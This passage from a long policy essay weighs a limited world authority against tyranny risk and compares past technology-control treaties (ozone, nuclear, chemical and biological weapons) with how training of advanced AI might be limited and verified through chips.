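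AI soldiers might matter more, because a dictator has always needed many people to carry out his orders. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow to save the Soviet Union, and failed partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. Machines that always obeyed would remove this check, as MacAskill fears. A ruler might also leave instructions to AI systems that outlived him, which would partly solve the problem of succession.

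The ruler would have to trust those systems, and whoever maintained them would be well placed to seize power. But if AI does weaken the restraints inside a country, rival states matter more as an outside restraint, which strengthens Caplan's argument. AI also makes the present system less safe, because one state with obedient machines might overpower the rest. Rival states would then no longer protect anyone, and Bostrom's objection would be more convincing than Caplan's argument.

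### One policy, one mistake

The economist Robin Hanson expects a world government to do badly for more ordinary reasons. Big countries are no more efficient overall than small ones, even though companies benefit from a large market, so Hanson infers that big countries' governments must be substantially worse. He expects a world government, as the largest of all, to promise more than it could deliver and to underestimate how serious local complaints were. It would also get less loyalty than nations do, because people unite most readily against outsiders. The experiment might end so badly that people would swear never to repeat it.

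But he also fears that it might not end. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson points to imperial China, where thinkers before the unification of 221 BCE agreed that only a single monarch over the known world could stop perpetual war. That belief helped the empire survive even when its army, economy and administration were failing. This is good evidence that the idea of unity can last, but weaker evidence that any one government would, because Chinese dynasties fell repeatedly, often to rebels or invaders, and the country was sometimes divided for centuries.

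A world government might collapse or it might last for ever, and either possibility is a reason not to create one too early. Hanson advises supporters to improve how large organisations work first, and to delay the first attempt until it is more likely to succeed. This is sensible if the dangers are distant, but it doesn't help much against a technology that arrives in ten years.

A central government also makes everyone share its mistakes. About 30 million people starved during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise China rapidly. Caplan notes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news because a warning sounds like dissent. Countries that had not adopted the policy could feed themselves and later gave Chinese reformers a model to copy.

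Suppose ten countries each have a 10% chance of adopting some disastrous policy, independently of each other. On average one of them will suffer, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If a single government chooses for all ten, the average number of countries harmed is the same, but there is a 10% chance that all of them suffer, with no country left to help or to show a better way.

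Now suppose that a mistake in any one country ruins all ten, as the release of an engineered pathogen might. The chance of disaster is then 65% with ten separate governments (1 − 0.9^10) and 10% with one. So the argument from shared mistakes is a good reason to leave schools, farms and most of the economy to separate states, but it can become an argument for central control where one country's mistake would hurt everybody. This supports a skeleton authority rather than a world state, provided that the authority makes no more mistakes than a typical country.

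### Whether a small authority stays small

Caplan describes how an international body with a narrow purpose might grow. Countries find that separate environmental treaties don't solve the problem, so they agree on one treaty to cover everything and put economic pressure on countries that stay out. Then they set up a global environmental agency. Because environmental rules affect nearly everything people make or use, the agency ends up running much of what used to be domestic policy. Caplan claims only that each step makes the next more likely, not that this must happen.

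The United States is the best-documented case of a central government's limited powers growing. Its Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, including the power to regulate commerce "among the several States". In 1895 the Supreme Court held that manufacturing was not commerce, and in 1918 it struck down a federal ban on trade in goods made with child labour. The Court changed course during the 1930s, and in 1942, in *Wickard v. Filburn*, it allowed the federal government to penalise an Ohio farmer for growing too much wheat, although he used the extra wheat on his own farm. The Court reasoned that if many farmers did the same, they would buy less wheat and so affect trade between states.

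The wording of the clause had not changed in over 150 years. The Court has since set some limits, ruling in 1995 that Congress could not use the clause to ban guns near schools. But the federal government has remained far larger than it was in 1789. In 1902 it accounted for about a third of all government spending in the country, and it now accounts for well over half. Federal spending rose from about 3% of national output in 1930 to about 23% in 2024.

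Much of this growth came from sources that a skeleton authority would not have. In 1913 the states approved an amendment allowing a federal income tax. Wars and the Depression created demands for spending, and voters wanted pensions and health care. An authority over uranium or AI chips would pay no pensions and might have no power to tax. The growth of federal power under the commerce clause is a more worrying precedent, because it needed only a broad word, a national emergency and a court willing to reinterpret the word. A power over "threats to security" could expand in the same way, but a power to license uranium enrichment would be much harder to broaden.

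The European Union began in 1952 as an authority over coal and steel in six countries. It now has 27 members and sole power over their trade policy and customs duties, and it runs a currency for most of them. It spends only about 1% of its members' combined income, so it has grown almost entirely by making rules. Every member had to ratify each of the main treaties that enlarged its powers. But the 1957 treaty also let governments agree unanimously to measures it did not provide for, and they used this to pass environmental laws before any treaty mentioned the environment. The European court also added to its power by ruling in 1964 that European law overrides national law.

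Some world bodies have stayed narrow. Countries founded the Universal Postal Union in 1874 to get letters across borders, and it still deals mainly with post. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave, because the union's rates made it very cheap to send small packages from China. The members changed the rules in 2019 and the United States stayed. The threat to leave worked, but the dispute was only about the price of postage.

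The postal union also can't force a government to do anything, so nobody gains much by stretching its powers. The Security Council is a better test because its decisions are binding. Its founders expected it to deal with attacks and wars, but in 2001 it ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, in 2004 it required laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups, and in 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace. Each decision was defensible, but together they show how broadly the Council can interpret a phrase like "threat to the peace", even when five countries have a veto.

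Two other bodies are more encouraging because they have kept to their subjects. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has dealt only with chemical weapons since 1997, although in 2018 its members voted, over Russian opposition, to let it name those responsible for attacks. The International Seabed Authority, which the United States has never joined, can license mining on the deep seabed outside national waters and has not moved into other subjects. So a body can keep to a short list of subjects for decades. But nobody has tested this with a body that could compel a great power, and governments would be far more tempted to use such a body for other purposes.

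### Lists, courts and expiry dates

A list of powers in the founding treaty is the simplest safeguard. It works best when it names physical things that inspectors can count, and worst when it names a purpose. But the trouble with denatured fuel showed that the list may need to change as the science does. Requiring every member to ratify additions would keep the list short but let any member block an urgent addition. Requiring a large majority, such as three-quarters of the members including most of the great powers, would be a compromise, though it would bind a minority to additions it had not accepted.

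Someone then has to decide whether the authority has gone beyond its list. Judges on the authority's own court may favour the institution they belong to, but if national courts decide, each country can excuse itself. Germany's constitutional court has long claimed the right to check whether the European Union has exceeded its powers, and in 2020 it rejected a ruling by the European Court of Justice on bond purchases. Such review restrains the Union, but in an authority over weapons, a country could use it to keep inspectors out.

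A sunset clause makes an authority expire unless its members renew it, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep it. Past expiry dates offer little reassurance to anyone who fears a permanent authority. The coal and steel treaty expired after fifty years, in 2002, and the European Community took over its work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. In both cases governments had come to depend on the arrangement. An expiry date also creates a danger, because a state that expects controls to lapse in two years has a reason to start preparing now.

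The authority can also rely on its members for money and soldiers, so that it can't act for long without their support. This may restrain it better than any written limit, but it gives the largest contributors the most influence.

### The right to leave

A right to leave seems to be the best protection against tyranny. If members can leave, the authority has to keep them reasonably content, as the postal union did. Britain left the European Union peacefully in 2020, whereas the southern American states' attempt to leave their union in 1861 led to a civil war.

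*New Thinking on an Old Dream*, by the economist James Yunker, points out that a country without armed forces would have nothing to back up a decision to leave a world government, even if it had a legal right to go. It therefore proposes a limited world government whose members may keep their own armies and are free to secede. A congress of world federalists at Montreux in 1947, by contrast, proposed disarming nations down to what their police needed. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn later argued that if states kept even a tenth of their 1960 armaments, a world police force could not reliably deal with aggression or revolt.

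Yunker, Clark and Sohn agree that national armies would let members resist the centre. Yunker sees this as the protection against tyranny, while Clark and Sohn see it as the return of the original danger. Yunker's view is easy to accept for ordinary subjects such as the post, where a country that leaves the union only has its letters delayed. But a country that leaves an authority over easily made pathogens in order to make one endangers everybody else, and the countries that most want to leave may be the ones the authority most needs to keep. Nazi Germany, for example, left the League of Nations in 1933, six years before it went to war.

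A long notice period helps if it gives the other members time to respond. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, so its neighbours had more than three years to stop it and failed. A country that already had the chips might need much less time to develop dangerous AI. The authority could let members leave but require them to hand over dangerous materials and equipment first.

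Even so, the state that left could start again, and the others would have to decide whether to use force. A skeleton authority can let its members withdraw from its budget, its votes and any tasks it adds later, but not from the central ban, at least where one violator could cause a catastrophe. On that subject, members would have to give up the right to leave that makes other international bodies fairly safe to join.

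### Extinction or permanent tyranny

Most people would rather live under a bad government than die, but Waltz warned during the Cold War that an attempt at world government might leave people "living a life worse than death". Caplan thinks an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. In the short run, tyranny leaves most people alive. Even in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, the deadliest totalitarian regime for its size, about 75% of the population survived. Whether tyranny is worse than extinction therefore depends on what people's lives are like under it and whether it ever ends.

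Bostrom counts a permanent world tyranny as an existential catastrophe, as he does extinction, because it would also destroy humanity's long-term prospects. But extinction is certain to be permanent, while the permanence of a tyranny can only be forecast, and every past forecast of this kind has failed. That favours taking some risk of tyranny to avoid extinction. Caplan grants that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action, but he thinks people who predict doom are usually wrong.

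*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, goes further and argues that a stronger global government would probably raise existential risk overall. If that is right, there is no trade-off to make. Bostrom's defenders answer that critics exaggerate his recommendations, since he described what would be needed if a certain kind of technology appeared. In a discussion of the same essay, one critic replied that even a pathogen able to kill billions would not require mass surveillance, because very good vaccines or protective equipment might be enough. That is plausible if people have time to develop them.

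The disagreement is partly about numbers. Suppose that a lasting tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction. On Caplan's figures, the risk of tyranny is about 25 percentage points higher under a world government than with the present number of countries. Ord's estimate of existential risk, one in six per century, comes to 84% over a thousand years. At that level, a world government would be worth having if it cut the yearly risk roughly in half. But if the risk is only 1% per century, it comes to less than 10% over a thousand years, and even a world government that removed all of it would add more risk of tyranny than that.

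A skeleton authority would be much easier to justify than a world state. If it added two percentage points to the risk of tyranny, it would have to prevent only about a fifth of catastrophes to be worth having, even if the risk of catastrophe were 1% per century. But if it were very likely to grow into a world state, it would have to meet nearly the same standard as one.

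## How technology control has worked without a world authority

Even a small world authority carries some risk, so it is worth creating only if ordinary agreements can't control the technology. Governments have tried agreements on ozone-destroying chemicals and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, with very uneven results. One reason is that cheating by a few countries makes some dangers intolerable but not others.

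### Total effort, best effort and the weakest link

Economists call protection from a shared danger a global public good. Everyone benefits, including countries that contributed nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. The economist Scott Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, sorted these goods by whose efforts decide the result:

- Aggregate efforts. Only the total counts. A tonne of an ozone-destroying gas does the same damage wherever somebody releases it.
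- Single best efforts. One country can provide the good for everybody. Researchers in the United States developed the main polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them.
- Weakest links. Everyone's safety depends on the country that does least. A disease that survives in one country can return to all the others.

Suppose nine countries out of ten do everything they should and the tenth does nothing. The world gets 90% of the protection if protection depends on countries' total effort, all of it if it depends on the best single effort, and none if it depends on the weakest.

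Smallpox was eradicated without a world authority, although eradication is a weakest-link problem, the kind that seems to call for one. According to Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), about $100 million in foreign aid, spent over roughly ten years, brought benefits worth some $1.35 billion a year. Poor countries saved lives, and rich ones could stop vaccinating. Every government wanted the disease gone, so none had to be forced, though some needed money and skilled help. Still, the campaign nearly failed, partly because donors held back.

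A government that wants something dangerous, such as a secret weapon, is hard to stop because money and advice won't change its mind. Barrett counts defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, since a pathogen released in one country threatens all of them. A vaccine against the same pathogen is a best-effort good, and one capable laboratory might be enough to develop it. The amount of compulsion needed to control a technology therefore depends partly on whether a defence against it exists.

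### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the standard example of a successful agreement. It protects the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The protocol at first required members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, by 1999, and later amendments banned them. Every country has now joined, and members have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to World Meteorological Organization figures in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026).

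Barrett credits much of this to the treaty's design. It took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Members then restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. Once countries making up most of the market had joined, a country lost more by staying out than it gained by avoiding the cost of new chemicals. The threat to restrict trade was believable because the restrictions protected members' own industries from competitors who still used CFCs. From 1990, rich countries paid poorer ones for the extra cost of complying, and had contributed $1.6 billion by the mid-2000s.

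Trade restrictions don't always work so well. The members of an Atlantic tuna treaty also imposed them, but the treaty had only about 35 members, so anyone who ignored the catch limits could still sell to many other countries.

The Montreal Protocol was also unusually cheap relative to its benefits. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits 170 times as large. By the agency's estimate, American benefits would have been 65 times the cost even if no other country had acted. Controlling most dangerous technologies offers no comparable return, and Barrett lists the ozone layer among the relatively easy successes.

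The treaty's most serious known violation came to light in 2018. Production of CFC-11 should have ended everywhere by 2010, but a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, found that emissions had risen by more than 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 25% (NOAA, *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*). Air monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded plumes of the gas, and researchers used weather models to trace where they came from. They found that emissions from eastern China had more than doubled, and that this explained at least 40% to 60% of the global increase (Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*). The gas had probably gone into insulation foam (NRDC, *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*).

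China's government closed illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level, according to measurements in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021). Global emissions fell by 26% in one year. Nobody had to threaten China with force or even trade sanctions. But the cheating had gone on for about five years before anyone exposed it. The delay was tolerable because the ozone layer responds slowly to the total amount of gas in the air. A five-year delay in finding a new pathogen or a bomb would be much worse.

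The ozone layer will take decades to recover because the old chemicals break down slowly. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade after unusual weather over Antarctica, but scientists still expect the hole to close by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that by the 1970s an American president might face a world in which 15 to 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Today nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

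The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, but they had to promise to negotiate on disarmament. The other members promised not to get nuclear weapons and to let IAEA inspectors check that their nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. Nearly every state has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea is the only country that joined as a non-nuclear state and then built a bomb.

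It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. The figure Kennedy feared may have been too high. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which also depended on it, to stop their weapons programmes. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. But allies that didn't want a bomb might have changed their minds if their neighbours were building them, and inspections gave them evidence that their neighbours weren't.

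Iraq exposed a serious gap in those inspections. Inspectors checked only what a country declared, and in the 1980s Iraq, a member, ran a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. They learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. An additional agreement introduced in 1997 lets inspectors take samples and visit undeclared places, and more than 140 countries have accepted it. In early 2003 inspectors in Iraq reported no evidence that it had restarted its nuclear programme. The United States invaded despite this report and later confirmed that the programme had not restarted.

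In North Korea, inspectors did their job, but governments failed to act on their findings. Samples taken in 1992, eleven years before North Korea left the treaty and fourteen before its first test, suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. The other powers then relied on talks and sanctions, since an attack could have started a war in which North Korean artillery shelled Seoul. North Korea has now tested six bombs.

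Iran is the current test of technology control without a world authority. Before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Inspectors would normally check such material every month. They have been unable to do so since the attack and have had no access to the bombed sites, Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports. They don't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

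On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports that observers saw the move as largely symbolic because Russia and China, which voted against it, can veto any penalty. Iran's nuclear chief said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Iranian members of parliament have prepared bills to leave the treaty, but Iran formally remains a member, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы*.

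Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* found no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to build a bomb, though nobody outside Iran can rule it out. The strikes wrecked much of the enrichment programme and left other governments knowing much less about it. They also gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors out, because a report on the damage would help an attacker choose the next targets. This is a bad sign for AI agreements that would use air strikes as a last resort, because those agreements also depend on inspection.

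The treaty has done much less to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, agreed that they needed fewer. Their last treaty, New START, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. New START lapsed on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on the two largest arsenals.

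### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then greatly expanded its secret programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 it accidentally released anthrax that killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was from two senior scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. In 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect, President Boris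 Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

Inspectors might not have found it much sooner. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and a sample that fits in a test tube can grow into tonnes within weeks. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system that members had negotiated for six years, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. Members have since resumed talks on verification but have not agreed on a system. Nobody has fought a large biological war since the convention began, but that may be as much because diseases are hard to aim as because of the convention.

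The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors and a much better record. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors had confirmed that all of it was destroyed by July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stock. This is the only time states have eliminated a whole declared class of weapons of mass destruction under inspection. Disarmament was easier because generals didn't value these weapons very highly. Gas masks and protective suits reduce their effect on trained soldiers, and the countries with the largest stocks also had nuclear weapons.

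Syria's government did value its chemical weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, perhaps as many as 1,400. Syria joined the convention within weeks, under the threat of American air strikes and pressure from its ally Russia, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that Syria's forces had used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine on several occasions. Russia vetoed an extension of that investigation. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, a new government finally invited the inspectors to look for what he had hidden.

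So the threat of force worked only partly, and against a weak state whose protector had agreed to the deal. The convention also lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice. No member has done so, though several have accused others of cheating. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, months after inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stock. Russia denies responsibility.

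### Where AI fits

These cases suggest that an agreement is easier to keep when few actors have the technology, outsiders can see what they are doing, a single violation does limited harm, and cheaters gain an advantage slowly. The entries for AI refer to the most advanced systems.

| Technology | Capable actors | Visibility | Is one violation tolerable? | How fast cheating pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
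| CFCs | Many chemical companies | Good, through air samples, but with a delay of years | Yes | At once, but only in modest profits |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine armed states, and a few dozen that could build a bomb | Good for reactors and large plants, poorer for small enrichment sites | So far, though each new arsenal adds risk | Years |
| Chemical weapons | Most industrial states and a few groups | Fair for stockpiles, poor for small batches | Yes for the world, no for the victims | Weeks, with limited military value |
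| Biological weapons | Most states and many laboratories | Very poor | No, if the disease spreads easily | Weeks or months, with doubtful military value |
| Advanced AI | A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China | Good for large data centres, poor for methods and copies | Disputed | Perhaps months, and possibly for good |

Building a leading system is the stage at which AI looks most like nuclear technology. The few factories that make the best chips all depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, so it can be detected through satellite images, power contracts and the heat from its cooling equipment.

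Once an AI model has been trained, controlling it is more like controlling biology. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and these fit on a few hard drives. A thief who copies them avoids the cost of training. Developers of "open" models publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can take them back afterwards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, found in May 2026 that the best open models were only months behind the leading closed ones.

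That gap matters, but it doesn't mean that small groups can build leading systems within months. Most of the best open models come from companies with large data centres, so a limit on large training runs would also apply to them. The limit would have to take effect before a model was published, though, and after first seeing a dangerous ability, governments would have only months before its general release.

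### Whether anyone could verify an AI agreement

The newsletter Regroup Playbook argues that nuclear-style verification of AI is "nearly impossible", because the IAEA deals with scarce materials, while AI is software that is easy to copy. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, reaches the same conclusion about a complete ban, citing the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users and the many systems that can contain AI.

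They are right about finished software, but a ban on large training runs would be easier to check. Inspectors could count chips, compare a site's electricity use with its declared activity, and ask for records of what the chips had done. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights during training. The developer would give inspectors its account of the training run, and they would repeat small parts of the run to check whether they got the same snapshots. This could expose a false account of a declared run, but it would not reveal a data centre that inspectors didn't know about, which was also the problem in Iraq.

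The regulation of oil tankers is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Governments tried for decades to limit how much oily water ships flushed into the sea, and mostly failed because nobody could watch every ship. In the 1970s they began requiring tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks. Port officials could easily see whether a ship had these tanks and could turn it away if it didn't, and Barrett reports that compliance was perfect. A similar approach for AI would build the rules into the chips, for example by making them report their location or limiting how many can work together. As with the tankers, this would depend on a few manufacturers and on buyers who need access to the market. But a government that makes its own chips could leave these features out.

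The preferred example in Regroup Playbook is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and leaves enforcement to national regulators, and pilots can report near misses without fear of punishment for an honest mistake. AI companies could use a similar system to report accidents. The aviation model works because every country wants planes to land safely and can close its airports to airlines that ignore the rules. It offers much less protection against a government that wants a dangerous AI system for itself, because that government doesn't need access to other countries to use it.

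### How long chips can serve as the point of control

Counting chips becomes less useful as training a given system takes less computation. If a system initially requires *R* times as much computation as the largest run that inspectors might miss, and better methods divide that requirement by *g* each year, secret training becomes possible after ln *R* / ln *g* years.

MIRI's draft treaty is based on an estimate that *g* is about 3. Suppose the first dangerous system takes 10^27 operations to train, and a country hides 1,000 H100 chips. Running at 40% of full speed, those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, so *R* is about 80 and control through chips would last about four years.

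| First dangerous run compared with the largest hidden run | Years of control if the requirement halves each year | Years if it falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 | 2 |
| 100 times | 7 | 4 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 6 |
| 10,000 times | 13 | 8 |

If inspectors could find hidden sites a tenth as large, that would extend the time by only about two years at the faster rate. Slowing the improvement of methods, as MIRI hopes to do by restricting research, helps more in the long run. Hidden chips also get better, which shortens these times.

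The outlook for chip controls may be better in one respect than the table suggests. A country that secretly trained a system on 1,000 chips could run only a limited number of copies on them, while its rivals might have millions of chips running newer systems. Chips therefore remain a useful point of control for longer if the danger comes from the number of AI workers or soldiers a government can run, but not if a single copy can help someone design a pathogen.

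On these figures, an agreement based on chips could last several years, perhaps a decade or so. It would not last until the mid-2050s unless progress in methods slowed a great deal. It would be most useful for buying time to develop defences, which depend on the most successful effort and don't need every country's cooperation.

### What great powers have given up

States may comply with a treaty because it requires little of them. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments mostly sign agreements they expect to keep, so good compliance doesn't show that the same methods would work for more demanding agreements. Compliance records also leave out demanding proposed treaties that states refused to sign, such as the Baruch Plan.

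No international regime has yet forced a great power to give up something it wanted, which makes these successes hard to extend to AI. The United States ended its germ weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. China's government had little stake in illegal insulation foam. Chemical weapons mattered little to countries with nuclear weapons, and those countries have kept their nuclear weapons.

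Great powers have sometimes given up things they valued in exchange for concessions. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, including modern ones both had recently deployed, and let each other's inspectors watch. They made this bargain as equals, with no authority above them. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, and nobody could make either side return to the treaty.

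The record therefore gives little support to the claim that treaties can stop a great power determined to build a dangerous technology. No world authority has ever tried to do so, so the record gives no support to the claim that one could. But great powers sometimes change their minds about what they want. President Nixon gave up germ weapons partly because they added little to American power but could give much weaker countries a cheap means of mass killing. Governments might come to see the most powerful AI the same way if they decided that they could neither control it nor keep it from others. At present the United States and China both regard it as a source of strength, which makes it more like the nuclear arsenals they have kept than the nerve gas and germs that great powers agreed to ban.

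## How governments above states have formed, and how long it took

No treaty has forced a great power to give up a weapon it badly wanted, but some independent states have given up much more, including control of their armies and foreign policy. They did so because they were conquered, struck a bargain, or both.

Conquest used to be the most common way to bring states under one government. The historian Charles Tilly counted about 500 independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Nuclear weapons have made conquest between great powers far too dangerous, because the victim can destroy the conqueror's cities. Unless a new technology takes away that ability, a world authority that includes all the great powers will require a bargain among them.

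### Four unions

The American states began with a loose league. Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, Congress could ask the states for money but couldn't tax anyone, and any one state could block an amendment. Rhode Island alone stopped a proposed import duty in 1782. Meanwhile Britain still held forts on American soil, and Spain closed the lower Mississippi to American trade.

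The delegates who wrote a new constitution in 1787 avoided the unanimity rule by providing that it would take effect once nine of the thirteen states ratified it. The new government started work in 1789. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when it ratified the constitution by two votes, days after the US Senate voted to cut off its trade. The Montreal Protocol later also set a threshold for taking effect and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

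The Swiss cantons had been allies for centuries before they formed a federal state. In 1845 seven Catholic cantons made a separate defence pact, and in November 1847 the others defeated them in a war that lasted less than four weeks and killed about a hundred people. The winners wrote a constitution in 1848 and put it into force even though several cantons had voted against it. Austria, Prussia and France had sympathised with the losing side, but revolutions that year kept them busy.

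In Germany, an elected parliament wrote a constitution for a united country in 1849 and offered the crown to the king of Prussia. He refused it, and the parliament, which had no army, soon collapsed. Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, later united Germany, partly through war. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, annexed several of Austria's smaller allies and formed a federation with the rest of northern Germany. The southern states joined during the war against France in 1870–71. Bavaria negotiated to keep command of its own army in peacetime, but everyone in the negotiations knew that Prussia had annexed Hanover after Hanover fought against it.

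The European Union has used no force against its members. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed a common authority over coal and steel to make war between France and Germany "not only unthinkable but materially impossible" (quoted in Jebari and Adler). Six countries signed a treaty to create it in 1951. A year later, when the Korean War made a Soviet attack on Europe seem possible, they signed another treaty for a common army. The French parliament refused to ratify the second treaty in August 1954, and the Union still has no common army. By the time of the vote, Stalin was dead and the fighting in Korea had stopped. Many French deputies also disliked the idea of German soldiers in any uniform, and NATO already protected France.

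| Union | Looser arrangement | Common government | Outside threat | Force between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1781 | 1789 (8 years) | Britain and Spain | None at the founding; civil war in 1861–65 |
| Switzerland | 1815 | 1848 (33 years) | Austria, Prussia and France | A short civil war |
| Germany | 1815 | 1871 (56 years) | France | The war of 1866 |
| European Union | 1951 | Not a state after 75 years | The Soviet Union | None |

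The eight years in the American case are encouraging for anyone who hopes for a world authority by the 2050s. But the Americans had recently fought a war together, and most of their leaders shared a language and a legal tradition. The table also leaves out failed unions. Egypt and Syria merged in 1958 and separated in 1961, and a federation of British colonies in the West Indies lasted only from 1958 to 1962.

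### Riker's bargain and the missing outsider

In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker argued that a federation is a bargain between politicians that requires two conditions. First, the leaders who propose the bargain want to control more territory, usually to meet a military threat or prepare for expansion, but are unable or unwilling to conquer it. Second, the leaders who accept give up some independence because they also fear an outsider, or want a share of a prize they couldn't win alone. Riker examined the federations formed since 1787 and claimed that both conditions were present in every one that lasted.

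His evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nearly every state has some threatening neighbour, and a historian can usually find one afterwards. A threat is also not enough to produce a federation, since Western Europe faced the Soviet Union for forty years and formed an alliance under American leadership instead. But if Riker is even roughly right that a threat is necessary, there is a serious obstacle to forming a world federation, because it would have no outside enemies. President Ronald Reagan told the UN in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if aliens attacked. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* counts the lack of outside enemies as a safeguard against tyranny.

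Deudney thinks that dangerous technology can take the outsider's place. He argues that small political units have merged whenever weapons made fighting between them unbearable, and that it would be surprising if this never happened for the whole planet. He doesn't think it is certain, because states may choose to live with the danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Wendt cites the philosopher Gregory Kavka's explanation that deterrence protects states in a way that it can't protect individuals who have no government, so states may prefer a tense stand-off to giving up their sovereignty.

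A dangerous technology can also give states less reason than a common enemy does to be among the first to join a union. Massachusetts and Virginia were both safer united against Britain even if Georgia stayed out, but two countries that give up a powerful weapon may be less safe if a third keeps it. And unlike an enemy army, the technology belongs to the members, who may hope to profit from it.

Covid-19 came close to testing Deudney's idea. It killed millions of people, and every government had reason to fear the next pandemic. In May 2025 World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted a pandemic agreement, but it expressly denies the WHO any power to order countries to change their laws, close their borders or require vaccines. The United States had already announced it would leave the WHO. A worse pandemic might have led to a stronger agreement, but Covid-19 shows that a shared danger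 can kill millions without leading states to accept a common authority.

A group of states could solve Riker's problem by treating the countries that refuse to join as the outside threat. In 1939 the American journalist Clarence Streit proposed a union of fifteen democracies that would share defence, trade policy and a currency, and would admit others later. The threat then was Germany and its allies. Starting with a union like this is much more plausible than starting with a conference of all nations. But it is dangerous if a nuclear power is left out. A union formed against China, for example, would give China a strong reason to arm.

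### The world federalist movement

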